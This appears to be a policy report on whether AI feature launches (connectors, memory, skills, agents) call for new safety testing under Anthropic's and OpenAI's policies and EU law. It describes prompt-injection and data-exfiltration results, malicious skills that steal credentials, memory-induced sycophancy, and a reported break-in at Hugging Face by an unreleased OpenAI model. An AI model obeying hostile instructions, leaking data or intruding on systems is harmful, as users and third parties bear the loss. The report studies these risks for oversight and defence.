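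Training helps agents ignore instructions they find on web pages. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent ignored 99.5% of irrelevant or hostile instructions on artificial web pages that it read as text. It ignored 95% in a harder set, which used its visual browser and drew on scenarios that testers had found while attacking the product. The o3 version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, ignored 89% in the harder set, so the failure rate fell by about half. OpenAI built these sets to be difficult, so the 5% failure rate does not represent ordinary browsing. The tests also left out the filters and other protections around the model.

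### Private data combined with a way to send it out

The risk of an assistant leaking private data arises mainly when it can both read private files and send messages. With only one of these abilities, it has either little opportunity to leak data or no private data to leak. A launch that adds file access and another that adds messaging can therefore be dangerous in combination, even if each looks harmless separately.

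OpenAI also tested this combination, and the results were worse. ChatGPT agent resisted 78% of attempts to extract sensitive data that was already in the conversation, and 67% when it had to fetch the data first. The o3 version of Operator had scored 80% and 75%. The failure rate on the second test therefore rose from a quarter to a third, in a product that could also connect to users' email and file storage.

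An assistant can also leak data without an attacker, for example by typing personal details into an online form. OpenAI tested the agent on eight tasks with a high risk of this mistake, and it passed all eight. This is weak evidence, because an agent that failed 30% of such tasks would still pass eight in a row about 6% of the time.

### Unvetted extensions in skill registries

The best-documented incidents involve OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. Its users extend it with skills, which are written instructions for the agent, sometimes with code attached. Anyone can publish one on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days. It also points out that the same skill text can allow different actions on different machines, because the host decides which tools the agent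 may use. A reader therefore can't tell from the skill alone how much harm it could do.

Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026, and on 1 February it disclosed a coordinated campaign to distribute malicious skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had contributed 677. The skills stole saved passwords, keys to online services and cryptocurrency wallet data. An attacker needed only a single file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

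Later counts differ widely on how common such skills are. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined a scanner with test runs and manual checks, and it cites earlier audits by the security companies Koi Security and Snyk. *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven registries, and *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) collected ClawHub's own warning labels.

| Count | Skills examined | Result | Share |
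|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 malicious | 11.9% |
| Snyk | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | 76 with confirmed malicious payloads | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 on ClawHub | 627 confirmed malicious | 0.9% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 in seven registries | 400 confirmed malicious | 0.3% |
| *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* | All those collected from ClawHub | Labelled suspicious or malicious | Over 30% |

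The last row is much higher because "suspicious" covers far more than proven malice. The two lowest shares are minimums, since the researchers confirmed only skills that their scanners had first flagged. Because one account can upload 677 skills, the share also depends heavily on whether the audit came before or after that account was removed.

Even if only a small share of skills are malicious, they can reach many people. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that Zenity Labs, a security research group, had found one family of malicious skills with 1.7 million downloads. The attackers had cloned existing skills and added the harmful code later, so a review at first publication would not have found it. But downloads don't equal victims, and the attackers in the January campaign had inflated their download counts. Malicious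 skills stayed in the news after that campaign was exposed. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a November report by the security company Acronis. Acronis's count may overlap with the earlier ones, so the totals can't be added together.

Registries scan for malicious skills, but MalSkills found 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that advertised security checks. Xiong and Zhang compared the three scanners whose results ClawHub displays. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills (38%). Two reviewers then judged a sample of 180 skills by hand. Of the skills they thought deserved a warning, the worst scanner had flagged about 22% and the best about 61%.

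Harm can be hard to spot partly because it can come from a combination of parts that look harmless. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations whose instructions include a backup step at the end. The backup script sends the file to a stranger's server. Backup steps and scripts that upload files are both normal.

Malicious skills are also hard to scan for because they are rare. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills, Zhao and colleagues' scanner caught 95.2% of the malicious ones, and 80.2% of its warnings were correct. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless skills. If it performed the same way across all of ClawHub, it would correctly flag about 600 of the 627 known malicious skills and wrongly flag around 15,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in twenty warnings would be correct, so somebody has to check them by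 hand.

Users do little to check third-party skills. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills they could read, 85% mentioned powerful actions such as running commands, using the network or reading credentials. Many useful skills need those powers, so mentioning them doesn't make a skill dangerous. These figures come from an open registry and may not hold for a store whose owner reviews each submission.

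### How memory shapes later answers

*PersistBench* (2026) uses the term memory-induced sycophancy for cases where a stored belief or personal trait shifts an assistant's answer towards the user's view, even though the answer should be the same for every user. For example, an assistant might change its answer about how many people the Fukushima accident killed because the user said months earlier that they distrust nuclear power.

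*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems. The models agreed with users' mistaken beliefs more often when they worked from a memory system than when they received the plain chat history. Much of the increase came from the extraction step, in which software condenses past conversations into notes. This may be because the notes keep the user's opinion but drop the surrounding doubts and counterarguments, though that is a guess. If so, developers could reduce the problem by changing what the memory system stores, without removing memory altogether.

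Memory doesn't make every model more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked memory profiles to more agreement, but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model is bad at writing the profiles. Information about the user didn't make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic either. A company that adds memory therefore has to test it with each model it serves, and test again when it changes how the profiles are written.

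### Misuse made cheaper

The risks described so far fall mostly on the user, but features can also help a user harm others by taking over slow and tedious work. Suppose a fraudster spends half an hour researching each victim and values that time at $10. The fraud is profitable only if the average victim yields more than $10. If an agent does the same research for 50 cents, the average victim needs to yield only more than 50 cents, even if the agent's work is no better than the fraudster's.

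OpenAI asked outside biologists to test ChatGPT agent for this kind of help. Testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the agent did better than o3 on tasks that required finding and combining many sources, and about as well on tasks that didn't. On ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. Ten questions is a small sample, and the testers had chosen ones that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other system compared with it. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if better access to sources explained much of the gain.

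A separate group of seven experts thought the agent could reduce days of research to minutes, mainly for people who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution.

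### Whether scaffolds lower safety scores

A scaffold might also weaken the model's trained behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or correcting a user's mistake. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the largest test of this described here. It tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered 2,617 questions in each of four configurations, for a total of 62,808 answers. Gringras excluded 2,696 answers, mostly because an older Gemini model had produced them by mistake, leaving 60,112 for analysis.

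The questions came from four safety benchmarks. One tests whether models repeat common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), another tests for social bias (BBQ), and a third for sycophancy. The fourth combines two sets of prompts to test whether models refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones that sound alarming.

In the first configuration, the model received only the question. The second was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a notepad and a text search limited to the prompt. In the third, the same model with different instructions acted as a critic and reviewed the answer, which the model could then revise once. The fourth, called map-reduce, split the question into smaller ones, answered each in a separate model call, and combined the results.

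Without a scaffold, 75.9% of answers were safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, to 68.6%, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Much of that drop seems to come from the test format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when map-reduce split a question, the calls that worked on the parts almost never saw the answer options, although the final call did. Gringras therefore ran a version that passed the options to every call, using 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ.

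| Model | Safe answers, no scaffold | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Gringras's earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported a recovery of 40 to 89% and concluded that the scaffold finding "was actually a format finding". The current paper is more cautious because restoring the options also changed the instructions to each call, so the comparison can't show exactly how much of the loss came from the test's format and how much from worse reasoning. No evidence supports the format explanation for Llama 4.

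Question format affects results even without a scaffold. When Gringras asked a set of questions in open-ended instead of multiple-choice form, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, and the share of unbiased answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. Some of the difference may come from the grading, because a language model graded the open-ended answers while a fixed rule graded the multiple-choice ones.

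The small average effects of ReAct and the critic also hide larger effects in both directions. The critic raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on the bias questions whose text contained the answer. Map-reduce made Opus 4.6 more sycophantic, lowering its score by 16.8 points, but made Llama 4 less sycophantic, raising its score on the same questions by 18.8 points. An average over models would therefore have been of almost no use to someone using either one.

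Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus, the map-reduce effect is smaller but still 5.6 points. A more important limit is that the scaffolds had no web access, memory or accounts to act in. The study is good evidence that a simple loop or a critic doesn't necessarily erode a model's trained behaviour on average. It can't show that a connector is safe, because it tests something close to p in the formula above but doesn't test n or L.

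Scaffolds can also be built to improve safety. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) used an automated search to design scaffolds of several cooperating agents. When the search optimized for safety, scores on safety benchmarks rose by an average of 79.4%, with no loss of capability.

### When safeguards offset the new access

Features often come with protections. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, limits what a faulty program can reach. A confirmation step lets the user stop a wrong purchase, and a log shows what happened. A company that controls the software can also switch a feature off for everyone.

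In the bill-paying example, a confirmation step that catches a share c of the bad actions reduces the expected loss to n × p × (1 − c) × L. To bring $260 a year back down to 10 cents, that step alone would have to catch 99.96% of them. Several looser limits can achieve the same reduction together. If the assistant reads mail only from known contacts, it might read two hostile messages a year instead of 52. If it can pay no more than $50 at a time, the loss per failure falls tenfold. Together, these limits reduce the expected loss to $1 a year, and a confirmation step that catches 90% of bad actions reduces it to 10 cents. This works only if the limits fail independently. A hostile email from a friend's hijacked account, asking for a plausible $40, could pass all three.

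Few users would insist on cutting the loss back to 10 cents, because the assistant now saves them work. Losing a few dollars a year may be a fair price for never paying a bill late. That reasoning doesn't extend to harm to other people, such as friends whose messages leak along with the user's.

A limit such as a spending cap is most reliable when ordinary software enforces it, because hostile instructions to the model can't change it. In ChatGPT agent, OpenAI restricted the command line's network access in software but trained the model to ask for confirmation before important actions. In tests, the agent asked before 91% of the actions that required confirmation, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and before 100% of financial transactions. OpenAI reports these results in its discussion of the agent's own mistakes, so they don't show how often the agent would still ask after reading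 a hostile instruction. ChatGPT Wallet later required a fingerprint or face scan, which puts the check outside the model.

New features can also undermine existing safeguards. On sensitive sites such as a bank's, ChatGPT agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation, but scheduled tasks are useful because they run while the user is away. OpenAI also switched off memory for the agent at launch so that attackers couldn't use hostile instructions to extract what it held. It said it might revisit this and several other restrictions. Lifting any of them would widen access without changing the model's weights, and whether that should prompt a new safety assessment depends on company policy.

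Withdrawing a malicious skill protects people who haven't installed it yet, but it doesn't recover a stolen password. The registry also has to act on what outsiders find. When *MalSkills* appeared, the platforms had received reports of all 400 skills that the study confirmed as malicious, but had not yet confirmed them themselves. While Xiong and Zhang were conducting their study, the registry's public change history and the text of its user comments became unavailable, making it harder for outsiders to establish who published what and when.

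Protections against accidents do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because the person asked to confirm an action is the one who wants the harmful result. To prevent misuse, developers have to rely on refusals, blocked sites and monitoring. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as transfers between accounts, and it refused in 89% of tests. The o3 version of Operator, which had fewer tools, refused in 98%.

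## What company safety policies treat as a reason to test again

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a policy on when they will test their systems for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only outcomes that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's policy covers existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. An assistant that pays a fraudulent bill or leaks a user's mail would not normally trigger a test under either policy, and both companies deal with such problems separately. A feature launch matters under these policies if it could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or attack well-defended computer networks.

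### Anthropic's six-month clock

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to evaluate its models every three months. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months in October 2024, and that rule lasted until February 2026.

The last version to contain it was 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic would run a preliminary check on new and existing models, then a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed in full. Meeting either of these conditions was enough:

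1. The model was "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which Anthropic defined as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute.
2. "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated."

A footnote listed "improved prompting and agent scaffolding" among the elicitation methods, so gains from software could require a new assessment of a model even if its weights had not changed.

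Effective compute works like the compute-equivalent gain, so a fourfold increase means an improvement equivalent to using four times the training compute. If ten times the compute adds 20 points on a hacking test, a fourfold increase adds 20 × log₁₀ 4, or about 12 points. A new tool that added 15 points would exceed that threshold. Anthropic might not have counted it, however, because the company planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the main stage of training, before a model has any tools. It also called measuring effective compute an open research question. The six-month condition covered this gap by using calendar time, because Anthropic had no metric for the effect of elicitation improvements.

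A fixed six-month schedule is easy to check, but it doesn't account for what the company released in the meantime. The next assessment would be due at the same time whether the company had added payments and email or only improved its prompts. A feature launched the day after an assessment could run for six months before the next one was due. Anthropic aimed to finish testing within about a month, so the feature could run for about seven months before that assessment was complete. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could order an assessment sooner but didn't have to.

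OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, signed-in websites, dots and Wallet within about 18 weeks in 2026. A company that runs assessments every six months could have launched all four between two assessments. With the original three-month interval, at least one assessment would have taken place between the first launch and the last.

Anthropic (2026) explains in its policy change log that it gave up the three-month interval because it had concluded that the deadline encouraged frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. Its latest evaluations had finished three days late, and it thought the extra days had improved the elicitation. Some evaluations had still left out basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and choosing the best, or letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low.

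That is a fair reason for wanting more time per test, but a weaker one for testing half as often, since a second team could have worked on the next assessment while the first finished. The techniques Anthropic left out are also ones a product team could add to a chatbot in an ordinary update.

### Risk reports since February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of its public models and some it uses only internally, and describes their capabilities, safeguards and overall risk.

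The rules on timing no longer mention effective compute or accumulated elicitation gains. Anthropic promises an extra analysis between reports when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public, but it sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". On a plain reading, adding a connector to a model already on sale doesn't qualify, because Anthropic has deployed no new model. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to assess the model and its new tools together as a significantly more capable model, though someone could argue for that reading.

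The periodic report still covers existing models, so a feature launch will eventually get some attention, but the report doesn't necessarily involve new tests. Anthropic must document evaluations and other evidence for each model, and it promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk. Neither commitment obliges it to repeat earlier hacking tests with tools released since.

The delay can also be as long as before. A report covers the situation up to a date as much as 30 days before publication. A feature launched the day after that date is left out of the report, and the next report may not appear until six months after the first, so the public could wait about seven months for an analysis.

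Another clause may apply to some launches sooner. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in the next report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. If Anthropic had written that an agent could not send email, for instance, a connector that let it do so would change a safeguard as well as add a feature. The clause would not apply to a launch that only adds something not covered in the report.

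Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a chapter on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The chapter deals at length with models working inside Anthropic and claims that catastrophic harm from outside use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use. It lists four main limitations, including the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale, but none of the four headings concerns new tools or wider access.

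The distinction between new models and new features became more important at the end of November. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argues there that the size of AI's risks depends on choices such as which safeguards developers build and how they test them. If the pause applies only to new models, most capability gains for customers during it will come from feature launches, which Anthropic's extra analyses were not designed to catch.

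Anthropic is also working on a policy about the pace of AI development. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company thinks rules against dangerous deployments may need a companion policy on how fast research proceeds. That would be different from a policy on how fast products change.

### A threshold that depends on access

One part of Anthropic's current policy does treat access as a source of risk. The policy lists "capability or usage" thresholds at which developers should take stronger precautions. One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity to pursue goals independently and conceal what they are doing. Such a system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely.

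A feature launch can change the first two of those properties without changing the model's skill. For example, an internal tool that lets a coding agent merge its own changes into the software that trains the next model would give the agent a new opportunity for sabotage without making it better at programming or deception. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems like this one, used extensively inside AI companies, and later perhaps to systems in government. An ordinary user's Gmail connector falls far below the threshold.

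The rules for extra analyses follow a similar division. A new public model requires one if it is significantly more capable. An internal model requires one, published within 30 days, if it could pose risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those Anthropic has already analysed in public. Wider access raises risk without raising capability, so it could in principle trigger the rule for internal models but not the one for public models.

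Even for internal models, the wording leaves unclear whether a new tool calls for a new analysis. Anthropic compares a model's risks with those of models it has already analysed, and the model that gained the new tool may be one of them. On a generous reading, Anthropic would compare that model's current risks with those in the published analysis, but on a narrow reading it has already covered the model.

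In one case, the trigger is what a company lets a model do. Any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research is, at a minimum, in scope for the next Risk Report.

### OpenAI's rule on "significant new features"

OpenAI's framework comes closer to naming feature launches. Version 2, from April 2025, tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High threshold, which requires strong safeguards before deployment, and a Critical threshold, which also requires them during development.

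The framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a Safeguards Report, its internal account of the protections in place. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents used only inside the company;
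- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding "significant new features", if this makes an earlier report on capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable";
- a minor update or smaller version of a model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

OpenAI's policy applies to deployments, so a deployment isn't exempt from testing just because the model's weights are unchanged. OpenAI must also run its automated tests before a covered deployment goes out, whereas a rule that requires tests at fixed intervals lets a feature launch before it is tested. On paper, OpenAI's trigger is better for feature launches than the one in either version of Anthropic's policy.

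How much OpenAI's policy requires depends on how the company interprets the words "plausible", "significant" and "reasonably". When it is unclear whether the policy covers a case, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, makes the final decision. OpenAI's management can accept or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

Some of the thresholds refer to tools. A model meets one definition of Critical in biology if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. A "tool-augmented" model meets one definition of Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems. A developer who applied these definitions strictly would test a model with the tools before offering them, and so would not be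 surprised by what the model could do when the tools launched.

OpenAI's safeguards can also depend on the surrounding software. Its framework accepts the argument that a misaligned model cannot cause harm because its permissions are restricted and it lacks the channels to act. That argument no longer applies once OpenAI grants the permission. The framework also accepts the argument that the people with access would not misuse the model, which is harder to defend after a launch opens it to everyone. If a Safeguards Report relied on either argument, such a launch would make the report inapplicable even though the capability test results were still valid.

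The rule is less likely to require a reassessment when a model already has the highest rating. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and launched dots on it four weeks later. Always-on agents might make attacks cheaper or more persistent, but Critical is already the highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI would have to reassess only if the launch undermined its existing reports or brought the system close to a threshold in biology or self-improvement.

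Under its framework, OpenAI evaluates models at their highest settings, with refusals largely removed and "the best presently-available scaffolds". It still treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model, and promises to follow new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". Unlike Anthropic's old policy, it sets no date for doing so. Anthropic's version 2.2 also required an informal forecast of how much elicitation would improve before the next round of tests, as a rough version of METR's safety margin.

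### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's own post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is less specific. It says OpenAI will "evolve" the framework to connect its safeguards across training and deployment and to better reflect the environments in which models operate.

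An emphasis on environments could bring access into the framework. OpenAI's emergency measures already took access into account. Right after the break-in, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed these workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. For models at least as capable as Sol, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involved tools. When it concluded in August that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about a fifth as much computing power as the workloads being monitored.

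These rules apply to a combination of model and tools, as a retesting trigger for feature launches would need to. They show that a company can write such a rule and accept the burden of following it. But OpenAI wrote them for its own research, and they require monitoring, not a new capability test before a feature reaches customers.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have released the new framework by early November. *Path to Astra* rates the model under the April 2025 framework, although that framework said OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said that a framework to codify this was in progress. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

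What OpenAI has published since August deals more with training than with product changes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, organises its safeguards by stage: research, internal deployment and external deployment. It has no separate stage for a change to a product that is already on the market. (OpenAI also has a document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses alongside the Preparedness Framework.)

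### Three launches under these policies

The launches below, none of which changes the model's weights, illustrate how the policies differ. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is no longer in force, but it is the only one of the three with an explicit rule for accumulated software gains.

| Launch | Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
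| A connector that reads and sends email | Required at the next six-month assessment; sooner at the officer's discretion | Model covered in the next Risk Report; no extra analysis | Probably uncovered |
| An agent builder open to outsiders | The same, and the tests must allow for scaffolds that outsiders could build | Model covered in the next Risk Report; no extra analysis | Discretionary for the builder; outsiders' agents uncovered |
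| A memory setting that triples a score | Required at six months; arguably at once if the gain on dangerous tasks equals four times the compute | Extra analysis only if Anthropic regards the result as a significantly more capable model | Required if it makes an earlier report inapplicable, which OpenAI decides |

OpenAI could reasonably leave the launch of the email connector outside its framework, because reading and sending email brings a model no closer to synthesising a virus. Most of the danger lies in hostile instructions and leaked data, which neither company's thresholds measure. A connector to an automated laboratory might use nearly the same software, but OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology refers to connected equipment, and a report based on a model without such equipment would hardly still apply. Whether a connector needs a test therefore depends on what it connects to. OpenAI's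 existing biological evaluations already cover some of this, including whether a system can order precursor materials online.

Opening an agent builder to the public resembles letting customers fine-tune a model, which OpenAI names as a change that may need assessment. In both cases, outsiders can produce systems that the developer never tested. This suggests that OpenAI should at least check whether its old reports still apply, though a builder that offers only instructions and familiar tools may not count as a "significant" change.

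Agents built by outsiders are harder to cover. They aren't deployments by OpenAI or Anthropic, so no trigger applies to them directly, and the model's developer has to anticipate them during testing. Anthropic's version 2.2 explicitly required testers to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker, and to allow for techniques that a moderately resourced group could use in the following months. OpenAI's promise to use the best available scaffolds has a similar purpose. Neither approach would catch an agent that succeeds because its builder has connected it to something the testers never thought of.

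Two settings that were already part of OpenAI's products raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 13.3% to 38.3%. This increase would give a safety team good reason to doubt its earlier results only if it had tested the model without those settings. Whether OpenAI has a reason to test again therefore depends on which scaffold it used for the original Capabilities Report.

Puzzle games are not a risk-relevant domain, so the tripled score alone would not have met Anthropic's old fourfold test. A 25-point gain on a hacking benchmark might have met it. If ten times the compute adds 20 points on that benchmark, a 25-point gain is equivalent to using about 18 times the compute (10^(25/20)). The equivalent increase is less than fourfold only if ten times the compute adds more than about 42 points. Version 3.4 contains no such calculation, and Anthropic could describe the same improvement as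 a better measurement of a model it has already analysed.

The policies' weakness is that they rely on someone to suspect that a routine product change might have taken a model past a dangerous threshold, and to commission a test to check. None of them would let a company ignore a feature that it knew had done so.

### Which launches received a system card

OpenAI published system cards for two of its agent products, Operator and ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's framework cites the Operator card as an example of its capability evaluations. The ChatGPT agent card came out in July 2025, the month the product launched. It is a good example of an assessment that covers tools and access as well as skill, but the product had new weights, so OpenAI would have had to assess it anyway.

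A card for a launch with unchanged weights would be a better test of the "significant new features" clause. OpenAI's safety page for October and early November 2026 lists two card updates, both named after models. One is an October update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the other is an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra. In the same weeks, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Pro several agents that work in parallel, and the page lists no separate safety document for that change. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI ties its safety documents to named models, because one month is a small sample and OpenAI also publishes on a separate site for deployment safety.

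A missing card also doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", which it doesn't define, but its framework can require internal reports for other deployments. Outsiders can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group considered the parallel agents and found the earlier reports sufficient, or never discussed them.

Anthropic more clearly separates system cards, which accompany models, from Risk Reports, which appear on their own schedule. Before the rewrite, it had also promised a sabotage risk report for each future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5, so that commitment too depended on a more capable model. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

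### The case for discretion

The companies have practical reasons for not testing every feature. OpenAI changes ChatGPT nearly every week, and Anthropic allowed about a month for a comprehensive assessment. At that pace, a company that fully assessed each weekly change would always have four or five assessments under way. Most would cover features such as sidebars, file formats and calendars, leaving specialists less time to assess a model that could help with a weapon. OpenAI runs automated tests widely and reserves expert investigations for the cases that need them.

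Fixed rules also become outdated. Anthropic dropped its original requirements to spend 1% of compute on elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer below each threshold, because it could not yet make confident predictions about the buffer. It argued more generally that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the risk warrants. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of its policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The published reports are meant to compensate for the looser rules.

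Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is an argument against pausing development, and a much weaker one against running another test, because a company would not lose its place at the frontier by delaying a connector for a week.

Critics of OpenAI's framework object that it gives the company so much discretion that there is little to enforce. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified". It says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had said little about how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The same complaint applies to the trigger for new tests, since a company that can decide what counts as significant can comply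 with its policy without testing any feature.

Others object to the framework's choice of risks. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion unconvincing, and reported that OpenAI's own model o3 had recommended reinstating it, at least as a research category. The omission matters for memory features because a system that remembers a user's beliefs and fears might become better at changing that user's mind. Under version 2, even a large gain in persuasion would not by itself bring the launch of such a feature under the framework. OpenAI replies that persuasion needs wider social remedies, and that its rules on political use and its monitoring deal with the rest.

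How a company uses its discretion also depends on who makes the decisions. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders can't easily tell how any reorganisation affected decisions about features, because neither policy requires the company to publish a decision not to test.

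When Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automated research, it acknowledged that ruling this out had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a sabotage report instead of relying on them alone. A shorter report would suit feature launches. Whenever a company adds a tool, a data source or a permission, it could publish a few lines naming the last test that covered the model, the scaffold used in that test, and the reason the result still applies. This would take hours instead of a month, and the company would still decide whether to test again. If a feature that nobody had thought significant was later involved in an incident, outsiders could check the reasoning published at its launch.

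## What the law treats as a new or changed model

The main frontier AI laws in the European Union, California and New York all determine which models they cover by the amount of computation used in training, which doesn't increase when a developer adds a new tool. The EU's rules still apply to some feature launches, because developers of the most advanced models must keep their risk assessments up to date. The two American laws largely let the developer decide whether a launch counts as a new or changed model.

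### Models and systems in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. GPT-6 Astra is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built around it. The rules for systems depend largely on what people use them for. The rules for models apply to the "provider", the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. A company that builds its own model into its own product must follow both sets of rules, so OpenAI couldn't avoid the model rules by selling only a chatbot.

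The heaviest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model more broadly than engineers do. They treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's life, so the six updates to GPT-4o would count as one model, even where the weights changed. The provider must assess systemic risk throughout that life, even if it releases no new model, and must do so more thoroughly at regular intervals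 and before key decisions.

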